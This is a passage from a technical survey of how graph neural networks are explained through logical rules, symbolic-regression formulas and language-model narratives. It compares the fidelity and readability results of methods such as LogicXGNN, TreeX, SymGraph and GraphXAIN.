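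The program estimates each tree's Shapley value, its average contribution to the GNN's performance over many combinations of trees, and keeps the highest-scoring ones as concepts. Symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits given data, then looks for a Boolean formula $f_c$ for each class $c$ that minimises

$$\text{Error}(f_c) + \alpha \cdot \text{Complexity}(f_c).$$

The error is the number of graphs on which the formula and the GNN disagree, and the complexity is the number of operators and variables. A larger $\alpha$ produces shorter, less faithful rules. The two stages have different targets, because the Shapley values measure how much a tree helps the GNN predict the *true* labels, while the formula has to match the GNN's own predictions, including its errors.

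A computation tree can contain the same node more than once. In the toy example, A appears three times in its own tree, and the program has to merge these copies before it can draw a molecule. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, found that GraphTrail's code for this step could put the wrong atom labels on the nodes and so produce impossible drawings, such as a hydrogen atom in a ring. GraphTrail's developers confirmed the problem to them.

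Geng, Zhao and colleagues then scored the rules of both older methods twice, once using the program's internal concepts and once using the subgraphs that users see. The second score weights the classes equally and counts a graph as wrong if no class's rule applies or if several do.

| Data | GLGExplainer: concepts → subgraphs | GraphTrail: concepts → subgraphs | LogicXGNN: subgraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
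| BAMultiShapes | 57.5% → 31.1% | 84.7% → 79.8% | 82.7% |
| BBBP (does a molecule enter the brain?) | 52.5% → no rules | 97.2% → 50.0% | 85.3% |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2% → 39.0% | 73.9% → 65.9% | 81.4% |
| NCI1 (activity against cancer) | 58.1% → 9.6% | 68.7% → 60.0% | 73.8% |
| IMDB (film casts) | 53.5% → 0.0% | 66.7% → 35.4% | 74.2% |

GraphTrail's result on BBBP is the impossible-molecule case from the worked example. None of the subgraphs it printed was chemically valid, so its rule never applied to a real molecule, and its fidelity fell from 97.2% to exactly 50%. This is the strongest evidence that fidelity has to be measured on the explanation people receive.

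The size of LogicXGNN's lead is less certain. The older methods had to match one exact picture for each concept, while LogicXGNN could also use a more flexible written condition. Geng, Zhao and colleagues report LogicXGNN's best result over several rule lengths. Their figures for GLGExplainer are far below the original ones. On BAMultiShapes, for example, they report 57.5%, while Azzolin and colleagues reported 96%. Geng, Zhao and colleagues mention that GLGExplainer is sensitive to random starting values, and they had to supply some of its inputs from their own method. They call all of GraphTrail's subgraphs for Mutagenicity invalid in their introduction, but their table lists 61.9% as valid.

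### How LogicXGNN builds its conditions

LogicXGNN avoids impossible drawings by taking all its subgraphs from real data. Each condition in its rules, called a predicate, has two parts. The first is the exact shape of a node's neighbourhood, stored as a short code. The second records which of a few important numbers in the node's vector are above their thresholds. A decision tree, which is a sequence of yes/no questions, chooses the numbers and thresholds. Another tree combines the predicates into rules for each class.

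The program then translates the on/off patterns into input features. Predicate 36 in the BBBP data, for example, requires a particular shape, plus one of two combinations of atoms and bonds:

- one position in the shape holds exactly one oxygen, and at least one of four marked bonds connects carbon and oxygen
- that position holds no oxygen, at least two of the four bonds connect carbon and oxygen, and none connects carbon and nitrogen

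A chemist can check this against any molecule. The program also shows the five most common subgraphs that satisfy the predicate and the share of cases each one covers, so users don't have to rely on a single picture.

On BAMultiShapes, LogicXGNN recovered the complete rule behind the data, that class 1 requires exactly two of the three shapes. Geng, Zhao and colleagues present this as a success, but the GNN they were explaining classified only 80.5% of the graphs correctly. The GNN therefore wasn't following the true rule, and recovering that rule is weak evidence that LogicXGNN describes the GNN's behaviour. Azzolin and colleagues' formula is better evidence that a logical rule can describe a GNN, because it reproduced an error the GNN made.

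They also report that LogicXGNN's subgraphs were more stable across three runs, scoring 67% on Mutagenicity compared with 40% for GLGExplainer and 37.5% for GraphTrail. But each run trained a new GNN. Two networks may solve the same task differently, and a faithful explainer should then give different explanations. Rerunning the explainers on one fixed network would show how much of the variation comes from the explainers themselves.

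### Rules that rebuild the model's scores

Most rule methods only reproduce the final label. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, try to reproduce the scores behind it. Their method, TreeX, clusters the GNN's own node vectors to find concepts and picks a typical subgraph for each. It then learns rules that require several things at once, each of which can have alternatives, such as

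$$(\text{nitro} \vee \text{nitroso}) \wedge (\text{benzene} \vee \text{pyridine}).$$

In GLGExplainer's format, each alternative specifies every concept as present or absent, so this invented rule would need nine alternatives.

TreeX also gives each rule a weight and a vector calculated from the vectors of its concepts. For a new graph, TreeX adds up the weighted vectors of the rules that apply and passes the total to the GNN's original final layer, which converts it into a score for each class. A user can therefore see how much each rule raised or lowered each class's score.

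Lu, Mills and colleagues measure success by the overlap between the GNN's probabilities and TreeX's. If the GNN gives 90% and 10% and TreeX gives 70% and 30%, the overlap is 80%. The average overlap ranged from 75.5% on NCI1 to 97.2% on a simple artificial dataset. Removing conditions about absent concepts raised the average error in the raw scores on Mutagenicity from 1.23 to 6.68. A highlighted subgraph can't show these conditions, because it can only mark what is present in the graph.

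They also removed the most important rules one at a time, and the score of the predicted class fell. But these scores were TreeX's reconstructions of the GNN's scores, so the test shows that the rules affect the GNN only to the extent that the reconstructions are accurate.

TreeX predicted the same label as the GNN for 89.0% of graphs on BAMultiShapes, 80.4% on Mutagenicity and 74.2% on NCI1. Lu, Mills and colleagues compare these figures with the published ones for LogicXGNN. The LogicXGNN figures come from separately trained GNNs and give each class equal weight, unlike the formula used for TreeX. On the two molecular datasets, Mutagenicity and NCI1, the methods differ by about one percentage point or less, so neither has a clear lead.

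### Rules from minimal sufficient features

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, August 2026) proposes a method that does give a guarantee, but only for simple graph convolution (SGC), a GNN with no non-linear steps between its rounds. When an SGC classifies papers, each word in a paper, or in a paper it links to, therefore adds a fixed amount to the score of each class.

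For each node, the program looks for an abductive explanation, which is a set of features that is enough to fix the prediction but would not be if any feature were removed. Suppose four words affect a paper's lead for "physics" over its only rival by +3, +2, +1 and −1.5, giving a total lead of 4.5. To test a set of words, the program assumes the worst case, in which all helpful words outside the set disappear and all harmful ones stay. It goes through the words in order and drops each one if the remaining words are still enough to fix the prediction.

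| Word tested | Lead in the worst case without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5 | drop |
| +2 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | keep |
| +1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | drop |
| −1.5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | drop |

The explanation is the single word worth +2. As long as it stays, deleting any of the other words cannot change the label. If the program had tested the word worth +1 first and then the one worth +2, it would have ended with the word worth +3 instead. That explanation is also correct, but the user doesn't see it.

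Cavalcante and Rocha write that the guarantee holds however the other features are set, but their calculation only covers deleting words that are present. Adding a word that favours the rival class could still change the prediction, and so could adding a link.

On real data, the guaranteed explanations are long, with a median of 32 word-and-node pairs for the Cora citation network and 292 for PubMed. The longest PubMed explanation has 45,288 pairs. Cavalcante and Rocha therefore train a decision tree on all the explanations to produce shorter global rules, but these rules have no guarantee. A condition in one of them might be "this word, in a paper one step away, is part of the node's explanation".

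| Data | New method: rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity | LogicXGNN: rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 6 | 2.5 | 100% | 4 | 1.8 | 100% |
| Cora | 77 | 8.1 | 90.7% | 318 | 9.4 | 78.6% |
| Citeseer | 72 | 9.5 | 83.5% | 445 | 9.6 | 76.6% |
| PubMed | 31 | 4.2 | 99.9% | 153 | 7.6 | 69.7% |

The new rules are fewer and agree more often with the model, but the comparison is biased in their favour. The program must run the model and get its predicted class before it can determine whether a word is part of a node's explanation. The explanation then consists of words that favour that class, so a decision tree can partly infer the class from the conditions. A fairer test would use only conditions that someone can check in the data without running the model, such as whether the word occurs one step away. The PubMed row needs particular caution because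 the model's accuracy there is 99.9%, compared with 74.4% on Cora and 61.7% on Citeseer.

### Models that consist of rules

SymGraph, by Geng, Zhang and colleagues, uses rules as the model itself instead of a neural network, so the rules cannot misrepresent the model. Like LogicXGNN, SymGraph describes each node by the shape of its neighbourhood and the features at each position in that shape. It then counts how often each description occurs in the graph, and a decision tree makes the prediction from the counts. A rule might require at least two rings of a certain kind and no star shapes.

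SymGraph can also distinguish a ring of six nodes from two triangles, because it stores the shape of the neighbourhood directly instead of passing messages. Its counts retain information that LogicXGNN's yes/no conditions lose, and restricting SymGraph to yes/no conditions lowered its accuracy on a protein dataset from 72.9% to 66.7%.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a model predicts as well as a GNN, using one version with a single decision tree and another with many (a random forest).

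| Data | GIN (a strong standard GNN) | SymGraph, one tree | SymGraph, forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| BAMultiShapes | 95.0% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Proteins | 68.5% | 72.9% | 78.9% |
| Mutagenicity | 83.0% | 81.4% | 84.8% |
| NCI1 | 81.2% | 76.8% | 84.7% |
| BBBP | 87.7% | 87.1% | 89.5% |

The forest matches or beats the GNN on all six datasets, but people can't read it as a set of rules. Geng, Zhang and colleagues call it a "gray-box" and explain it with a list of important features. The readable version scores 0.6 to 4.4 points below the GNN on all three small-molecule datasets. That gap may be acceptable to a chemist who wants to understand a property, but less so to a company screening a million compounds.

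SymGraph also does not help someone who wants to know what an already trained GNN does, because a readable model of the same data may solve the task differently from the GNN.

### Large graphs with rich features

Molecules are a favourable test for methods based on motifs, because they are small and built from a few elements. The same nitro group occurs in hundreds of them. Each node in a citation network is a paper with its own words, and Cora has 1,433 word features. Even with just 20 independent yes/no features, each as likely to be on as off, the chance of two nodes matching exactly would be about one in a million. Real features are less random, but an exact copy of a whole subgraph, including the words of every paper in it, is still very unlikely.

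Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GnnXemplar*, tested motif methods on such data. They adapted GLGExplainer to node classification by cutting out each node's neighbourhood and treating it as a separate graph.

| GLGExplainer's result | Datasets |
|---|---|
| No formula | Cora, Citeseer, Amazon ratings |
| Out of memory | WikiCS, ogbn-arxiv, Questions |
| Fidelity of 22% | Minesweeper |
| Fidelity of 30% | BA-Shapes |

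GLGExplainer failed completely on six of the eight datasets. Two other methods, which describe a class by a list of typical subgraphs, reached between 47% and 56% where they worked. GLGExplainer's designers had tested it only on whole-graph classification, and a rival team adapted it here, so better tuning might have prevented some of the failures. But tuning would not make exact motifs recur. Searching for one graph inside another can also take time that grows exponentially with graph size.

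The methods that work on these graphs use looser conditions. Cavalcante and Rocha's rules test whether a word appears in any paper at a certain distance. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues use conditions on whole neighbourhoods, such as the share of neighbours in a given class, and report fidelities of 78% to 93% on the same eight datasets. These conditions are closer than an exact subgraph to how a GNN pools its messages.

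Datasets with many graphs pose a different difficulty from datasets with large graphs. Geng, Zhao and colleagues tested LogicXGNN on three collections of social networks with up to 203,088 graphs. GLGExplainer and GraphTrail did not finish within 12 hours on any of them. LogicXGNN did finish, with fidelities of 87.4% for Reddit threads, 65.0% for GitHub and 59.7% for Twitch. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the Twitch rules explain very little of the model's behaviour.

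### Are the rules readable?

Long lists of rules are a poor summary. The 77 rules for Cora have about 620 conditions in total, and LogicXGNN's 318 rules have about 3,000. A user with a question about one paper has less to read, because a decision tree assigns each paper to exactly one rule, with about eight conditions on average. Reading Cavalcante and Rocha's ten most widely applicable rules also gives a fair overview, as they cover 80% of the papers in Cora.

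A short rule can still be hard to understand. "Mutagenic if it contains a nitro group" is easy for a chemist because the concept has a name. GLGExplainer produces only numbered clusters with example subgraphs, and the researchers supplied the names in its published formulas. In the hospital data, the concepts are contacts such as "nurse and patient", but their average purity is 0.78, so the labels don't fit everything in their clusters. LogicXGNN's clauses for BAMultiShapes include pairs such as predicates 280 and 113, which mean a wheel and a grid, but only someone who already knew which shapes to expect could easily have worked that out.

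One way to get names is to build rules from the formal vocabulary of a field. Chemists, for example, describe parts of molecules in a notation called SMARTS, where `[CX3](=O)[OX2H1]` stands for a carboxylic acid group. Geng, Zhang and colleagues show that many of SymGraph's conditions translate directly into SMARTS. Examples include aromatic nitro groups for mutagenicity and carboxylic acids for molecules that don't enter the brain, both of which agree with published chemistry. Chemists can paste such a pattern into ordinary software and find every compound that matches it, which they can't do with a picture of a cluster.

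Other fields have ontologies, which are formal lists of named classes and relations. Their usual language, description logic, can express counts such as "has at least two atoms that are oxygen", much as graded modal logic can. This makes it a natural choice for explaining GNNs on knowledge graphs. *EDGE* (2024), a framework for evaluating explanations of node classifiers on knowledge graphs, compares logical explanations with subgraphs. The two are hard to score on the same scale because a logical expression is true or false of every node, so it can be used to predict the model's output across the whole graph, while a subgraph explains one node and needs an extra rule to predict anything about another. If the GNN relies on a pattern that the ontology has no term for, the closest logical expression will misdescribe the model, even though it will look familiar to an expert.

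There is very little evidence on whether people understand these rules. Azzolin and colleagues justify using few concepts by citing a 1956 psychology paper on the limits of memory, rather than by testing their formulas on people. The main experiments on LogicXGNN, TreeX and the abductive rules use automatic scores. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues surveyed 60 people, but asked whether they preferred text to drawings.

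It would be easy to test whether people understand a rule, because each rule gives a definite prediction. Researchers could give people a rule and ten new graphs and ask how the rule would label them. One group could see named concepts, another one picture per concept, and a third five pictures per concept. In the ten-molecule example, people shown only the benzene picture would probably mislabel the two molecules with pyridine rings, and the experiment would measure how often that happens.

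## Can a graph model's behaviour be summarised as an equation?

Amounts are awkward to express as logical rules. For example, a rule that labels a paper "physics" when more than 60% of its citations are to physics papers needs a long list of alternatives in logic, but it can be written as the inequality $p/(p+o) > 0.6$, where $p$ and $o$ are the numbers of physics and other citations. Equations also suit GNNs that predict a quantity, such as energy, instead of a label.

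GraphTrail uses symbolic regression to find Boolean rules, but researchers more often use the technique to find arithmetic formulas. A symbolic regression program starts with random formulas, keeps those that are short and fit the data well, alters and combines them, and repeats. It returns the most accurate formula it has found at each length.

### From moving particles to a force law

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, applied symbolic regression to the parts of a trained GNN. They simulated groups of four or eight particles that pull or push on one another according to a known law, then tried to recover the law from the network:

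1. **Train the GNN.** Each particle is a node, and every pair of particles shares an edge. The GNN learns to predict each particle's acceleration at a given moment.
2. **Keep the messages small.** During this training, the researchers limit how many numbers a message can usefully contain.
3. **Record the messages.** They take the number in the message that varies most and record its value for 5,000 pairs of particles.
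4. **Fit a formula.** Symbolic regression looks for a short formula that gives this number from the properties of the two particles.
5. **Replace the network.** The formulas take the place of the GNN's learned functions, and the researchers fit the constants again.

The GNN has the same structure as Newtonian mechanics. A message corresponds to the force between two particles, the sum of the messages corresponds to the net force, and the update corresponds to dividing by mass. But training only rewards correct accelerations, so the messages don't have to be forces. Whether the messages matched the forces depended on step 2. The table shows the results for a force that falls with the square of the distance ($1/r^2$) in two dimensions, and the number of laws recovered across eight test systems.

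| Limit on the messages | Prediction error | Match between messages and true forces ($R^2$, 1 is perfect) | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (100 numbers) | 1.6 | 0.004 | 0 of 8 |
| One number per dimension of space | 1.6 | 0.993 | 8 of 8 |
| Penalty on large values | 1.2 | 0.990 | 6 of 8 |
| Penalty on values that differ from random noise | 9.3 | 0.770 | 4 of 8 |

The unrestricted network predicted accelerations as well as the one with the tightest limit, but its messages did not resemble forces. The method therefore works on GNNs trained to be readable, and may find nothing in an equally accurate GNN trained in the usual way. The outcome can also depend on the search program. Cranmer and colleagues report that, for springs in three dimensions with the noise penalty, one program failed and another succeeded.

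### What the formula for a message means

For the $1/r^2$ force in three dimensions, the search returned

$$\text{message} \approx \frac{0.021\,m_2\,\Delta x - 0.077\,m_2\,\Delta y}{r^3}.$$

Here $m_2$ is the mass of the other particle, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the displacements to it along two axes, and $r$ is the total distance. The $r^3$ is correct, because the displacement in the numerator cancels one power of $r$ and leaves $1/r^2$. But the pull along the $x$ axis should have only $\Delta x$ in the numerator, and this message combines $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$.

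Cranmer and colleagues explain why. Suppose the GNN predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore the masses. With one neighbour, the update function $U$ must turn the message $e$ into the force $f$. With two neighbours, it receives the sum of the messages and must return the sum of the forces:

$$U(e_1 + e_2) = f_1 + f_2 = U(e_1) + U(e_2).$$

This makes $U$ linear. If a message contains as many numbers as the force has components, $U$ can be reversed, so the message is a linear transformation of the force, such as a rotated or stretched version. The transformation cannot be identified from the accelerations, because $U$ undoes it.

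For example, suppose a mass of 25 at (3, 4) and a mass of 50 at (0, −5) pull on a particle of mass 1 at the origin, each from a distance of $r = 5$. With the gravitational constant set to 1, each mass $m_2$ exerts a force $(f_x, f_y) = m_2(\Delta x, \Delta y)/r^3$. Suppose the GNN sends the message $(2f_x + f_y,\; f_x - f_y)$ instead of this force.

| | True pull | Message |
|---|---|---|
| From the mass of 25 | (0.6, 0.8) | (2.0, −0.2) |
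| From the mass of 50 | (0, −2.0) | (−2.0, 2.0) |
| Sum | (0.6, −1.2) | (0, 1.8) |

The update recovers both components of the net pull exactly, as $(0 + 1.8)/3 = 0.6$ and $(0 - 2 \times 1.8)/3 = -1.2$. Symbolic regression on the first number in the message would give $m_2(2\Delta x + \Delta y)/r^3$. A physicist can learn from this formula that the pull grows with mass and falls with the square of the distance, but cannot learn its direction or absolute strength. The first number sums to zero over the messages here, although the particle feels a force along both axes.

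Energy avoids the problem of direction because it is a single number. When Cranmer and colleagues built a GNN that adds up energies between pairs of charged particles, the search found $0.0019\,q_1q_2/r$, which has the correct form. It also found three terms that don't contain $r$. Two depend on the charges and look meaningful, but they have no effect on how the particles move.

### Two particles at a time

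The GNN makes the search feasible because it applies the same message function to every edge. In two dimensions, the formula needs only seven inputs (two masses, two charges, $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$ and $r$), however many particles there are. A single snapshot of eight particles provides 56 examples of the function, one for each ordered pair.

Fitting the message and the update separately also makes the search smaller. If each could be any of a billion formulas, a joint search would consider $10^9 \times 10^9 = 10^{18}$ combinations, while two separate searches would consider $2 \times 10^9$ formulas in total. When Cranmer and colleagues ran the search on raw data from six particles without a GNN, they got a formula that fitted badly and made one particle's acceleration depend on a seemingly arbitrary selection of the others' coordinates.

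The researchers helped the search by supplying displacements and distances instead of raw positions. They also had to know the number of dimensions to set the tightest limit on the messages. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) removed the need to know the number of dimensions by pruning unneeded numbers from the messages during training, and recovered the laws for charges, springs, and $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ forces. Miles Cranmer worked on both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Tan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on planetary motion. Those networks predicted accurately, but symbolic regression found a different force law for each sample instead of Newton's.

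### Formulas for unknown relationships

Recovering a law that the researchers put into the data is a fair test of the method, but it teaches physicists nothing new. Cranmer and colleagues therefore also tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the universe is around each halo. Their data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. The GNN's messages turned out to contain only one useful number, and the search produced

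$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + e_i/(C_2 + C_3 M_i), \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w(d_{ij})\,(M_j + C_4), \qquad w(d) = \frac{1}{(C_6\, d)^{C_7} + C_5},$$

where $M$ is a halo's mass, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos, $w$ is the weight of a neighbour at that distance, and $C_1$ to $C_7$ are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand, which has only three fitted constants.

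The formula's fitted exponent $C_7$ is 20.3, so a neighbour's contribution stays almost constant up to a certain distance and then nearly disappears. It falls from 88% of its maximum to 15% as the distance grows by a fifth. This is close to the hand-designed formula, which adds up all the mass within a fixed radius. Readers who see the formula without its fitted values would wrongly think that a neighbour's influence fades gradually with distance.

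Cranmer and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the densest fifth of the halos, and used those halos as a test.

| | Error on the training halos | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

This is good evidence that the formula describes dark matter, but weaker evidence that it explains the GNN, because a formula that does so much better than the network on the densest halos must make different predictions there. The researchers also fitted the final constants to the data rather than to the GNN's outputs.

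In *A universal equation to predict Ω_m from halo and galaxy catalogues*, Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) went further in adapting both the network and the formulas. Their GNN estimated matter's share of the universe's energy from the positions and speeds of halos. To keep the search for formulas manageable, they reduced the GNN to one round of message passing with two numbers per message, which raised its error from about 5.6% to 6.4%. The five formulas that replaced it had an error of 6.7%. The researchers had edited the message formulas by hand to depend only on differences in speed, which made them simpler and more accurate but less faithful to what the network computes.

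The same formulas worked on simulated galaxies, where the GNN had failed. Their average error was about 9.4% after Shao and colleagues left out catalogues with unusual numbers of galaxies and refitted one constant for each family of simulations. Anyone applying the formulas to real galaxies would first have to choose a value for that constant.

### Numerical schemes and noisy measurements

Engineers simulate heat by dividing an object into small cells and updating each cell's temperature from its neighbours, much as a GNN updates its nodes. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2025), in *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks*, trained a GNN on graphs with just two cells. Symbolic regression then found these formulas for the message and the update:

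$$e = c\,\frac{A}{\delta}(T_N - T_P), \qquad T_P^{\text{new}} = T_P + \frac{\Delta t}{V}\sum e + \Delta t\, S.$$

Heat flows into cell $P$ in proportion to how much warmer its neighbour $N$ is. The flow increases with the length $A$ of the side they share and decreases with the distance $\delta$ between their centres. The update is exactly the standard first-order scheme, which adds up the flows, scales the total by the time step $\Delta t$ and the cell's size $V$, and adds any heat from a source $S$.

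This success is partly puzzling because all the training cells were identical triangles. $A$ and $\delta$ never changed, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether the flow depends on $A/\delta$ or, say, on $A$ alone.

Garnier and colleagues also trained two larger GNNs without giving them the correct temperatures, penalising them only for violating the heat equation. One learned the classic midpoint scheme, which first estimates the temperatures half a time step ahead. The other added a correction from cells two steps away in the graph. Both were more accurate than the first-order scheme, although the one with the correction performed poorly as the time step approached the stability limit.

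Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data*, tested whether the approach tolerates measurement errors. With 0.2% noise added to data on a vibrating surface, their method found

$$u = \sin(3.1416x)\,\sin(3.1416y)\,\cos(3.1416t).$$

This formula matches the simulated wave almost perfectly, but it describes only that wave. Unlike the law of motion, which relates a point's acceleration to the shape of the surface around it, the formula would not cover a wave with twice as many ripples. Chen and colleagues had given the update function the coordinates $x$, $y$ and $t$, so it could describe the wave without using any messages, and the formula does not show how neighbouring points affect each other. The same thing happened with a swirling fluid when the data had no noise.

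Luck also seems to affect the search. The error for the wave was nearly two million times higher without noise than with 0.2% noise.

### The price of a short formula

The list of candidate formulas for the $1/r^2$ force in two dimensions shows how much each addition helps. Cranmer and colleagues measure a formula's complexity by counting its variables, constants and operations, giving extra weight to operations such as logarithms.

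| Formula for the message | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| $-184\Delta y/r^2$ | 8 | 914 |
| $-142m_2\Delta y/r^3$ | 12 | 160 |
| $(31.6\Delta x - 152m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 16 | 69 |
| $(3.61 + 20.9\Delta x - 154m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 18 | 42 |
| $(6.07 + 19.9m_2\Delta x - 154m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 20 | 18.4 |
| the formula in the row above with slightly different constants, plus 0.162 | 22 | 18.0 |

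The selection rule favours the formula that gives the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. This drop is $\ln(914/160)/4 \approx 0.44$ from complexity 8 to 12 and 0.42 from 18 to 20, so the rule narrowly favours the formula with complexity 12. That formula has the right dependence on mass and distance but leaves out $\Delta x$, and its error is almost nine times that of the formula with complexity 20.

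The trade-off between simplicity and accuracy is harsher for chemistry and materials. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (Yao, Reuter and Xu, 2026) converts a whole GNN into formulas layer by layer, then removes the terms that matter least. The table gives the typical error at three stages. The errors in the last column are calculated on data that includes the training data, so they may be higher on new data.

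| Predicted property | Most flexible formula | Version chosen for shortening | Final short formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap of a solar-cell material | 0.0027 eV (397 terms) | 0.0049 eV (304 terms) | 0.0163 eV |
| Energy of molecules binding to metal surfaces | 0.23 eV (1,912 terms) | 0.27 eV (801 terms) | 0.66 eV |
| Energy of dissolving a molecule in water | 1.40 kcal/mol (219 terms) | 1.16 kcal/mol (220 terms) | 1.81 kcal/mol |

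A formula with 304 terms is too long for anyone to understand, let alone one with 1,912. The short formula for the band gap has two terms and a constant. One term depends on the atom whose bonds are longest on average, and the other on the atom whose bonds point most strongly out of the plane. A materials scientist can discuss this formula, but its error is six times that of the longest version.

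The short formulas were also hardly more accurate than those that symbolic regression found without a GNN, using simple averages or descriptors chosen by experts. For binding to metals, the errors were 0.66 eV with the GNN and 0.69 eV without it. For dissolving in water, they were 1.81 and 1.87 kcal/mol. The main reason to use the GNN is therefore the local detail it keeps. On molecules that attach to a surface at three or more points, the GNN's formula was closer to the true value in 56 of 88 cases.

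### Data without a short law

These successes come from physics, chemistry and astronomy, where a few variables can be enough, short laws often exist and readers know what the symbols mean. Citation networks and most social data are different. With Cora's word features, a message between two papers has 2,866 possible inputs. There are about 3.9 billion ways to choose three of them, compared with 35 for the seven inputs of the particle problem, not counting the ways to combine the chosen inputs in an equation.

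A smaller message makes it easier to find an equation, but Chen and colleagues warn that it may lose effects that matter. There is also little reason to expect a short law for why people become friends. If the features come from a language model, even a short formula such as $0.3x_{412} - x_{77}$ would mean nothing to a reader. Researchers could first reduce the data to a few named quantities, such as the share of physics citations, but the GNN may rely on something they left out.

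### Can scientists read the formulas?

There seems to be no study in which scientists had to use a formula extracted from a GNN. The nearest evidence comes from Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, who tested how well people read randomly generated formulas. They received 334 responses to an online survey, mostly advertised to university staff, students and mathematics enthusiasts. Participants estimated a formula's output, for example, or judged whether it stayed within limits. The researchers combined accuracy and confidence into a percentage and fitted

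$$79.1 - 0.2\ell - 0.5n_o - 3.4n_f - 4.5n_c.$$

Here $\ell$ is the formula's length, $n_o$ is the number of operations, $n_f$ is the number of operations, such as sines and powers, that are not basic arithmetic, and $n_c$ is the number of times one of these non-arithmetic operations is directly inside another. Adding "$+\,x$" to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 points, while putting a sine inside another sine lowers it by 8.6. The equation explains only about half of the variation in the scores, but it suggests that length alone is a poor guide to readability.

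Some formulas from GNNs have this kind of nesting. One by Shao and colleagues contains the square root of the logarithm of 0.16 raised to a weighted sum. Together, the logarithm and the power only multiply the sum by a constant, but readers still have to work through both operations.

*Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) asked 23 doctoral students and people with doctorates to rate how close an estimated equation was to the true one. Their ratings followed the number of edits needed to turn one equation into the other more closely than how well the estimate fitted the data. The study tested whether people could see a resemblance to a correct equation, which isn't available for a new discovery.

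A formula is also easier to follow than to explain. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) distinguishes between a model whose behaviour is easy to follow and one whose mechanism people understand. The dark matter formula fits the first description better than the second. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why nearby mass matters, but described other differences from the hand-designed formula as "less clear" and left them for a later study.

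## Are written explanations easier to use than drawn ones?

Formulas and logical rules can express reasons that a drawn subgraph can't, but not everyone finds them easy to read. Researchers have therefore begun to use large language models to explain GNNs in ordinary sentences. People who compare these texts with drawings usually prefer the texts, but it is much less clear that the texts help them make decisions. A language model can also easily give a reason that played no part in the GNN's prediction.

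### From a subgraph to a story

GraphXAIN, which Cedro and Martens presented in 2024, puts the output of an ordinary explainer into words. In their tests, GNNExplainer picked out the seven most important nodes and seven most important features. The program put these into a prompt, along with the GNN's prediction, the nodes' labels and feature values, and some background on the dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4o then turned the prompt into about two paragraphs of text.

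One of their GNNs predicts whether a professional basketball player earns more than the median, using the player's statistics and Twitter contacts. For player 57, it predicted a high salary. GPT-4o attributed this prediction to the player's position (small forward), number of games and height, and to contacts with three well-paid players. It also mentioned a heavily weighted link to a low-paid player, without explaining how that link could have supported the prediction.

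Cedro and Martens call such a text a narrative because it connects the facts as causes and effects, whereas a description would only list them. They cite research on science communication to argue that narratives are easier to understand and remember.

They then asked 20 people who work in machine learning or data science to rate three formats from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each participant saw every format twice, once for a basketball salary and once for a predicted film rating. Bold type marks a significant improvement over the subgraph and scores alone.

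| Statement about the explanation | Subgraph and feature scores | Text | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is understandable | 3.3 | **4.3** | **4.4** |
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | **4.2** |
| It gave me insight into the factors involved | 3.9 | 4.2 | **4.4** |
| I am satisfied with its clarity and thoroughness | 3.0 | **3.8** | **4.0** |
| It makes me confident in the prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | **3.9** |
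| It is convincing | 3.2 | **3.8** | **4.1** |
| It is suitable for communicating predictions to others | 2.8 | **3.8** | **4.2** |
| I would probably use it in future | 3.2 | 3.6 | **4.0** |

The text did significantly better than the drawing on four of the eight statements, and the two together did better than the drawing alone on all eight. Adding the drawing to the text made a significant difference only to how suitable people found the explanation for communicating predictions. Nineteen of the 20 participants called the written narratives a useful addition.

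These are the opinions of specialists, although Cedro and Martens designed the method partly for people who find subgraphs too technical. The study also can't separate the benefit of a story from the benefit of extra information, because GPT-4o's texts included general knowledge about basketball and cinema that the subgraph and scores could not show. A plain written list of the same facts would have been a useful fourth format. Cedro and Martens printed such a list in their paper and judged the narrative clearly better, but they did not ask the participants to compare the two.

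### From typical nodes to a rule

GnnXemplar (Armgaan and colleagues, 2025) explains a whole class instead of a single prediction. Its language model writes code before it writes prose.

1. **Find typical nodes.** For every training node, the program looks among the nodes with the same predicted label and lists the five whose vectors are most similar. A node that appears on many of these lists is typical of its class.
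2. **Choose a few of them.** The program picks the node that appears on the most lists, then the node that adds the most lists not yet covered, and continues until it has covered 95% of them. It calls the chosen nodes exemplars.
3. **Write a rule.** For each exemplar, a language model receives a sample of nodes that the exemplar covers and a sample of nodes that it doesn't. It writes a short Python function that should return 1 for the first group and 0 for the second.
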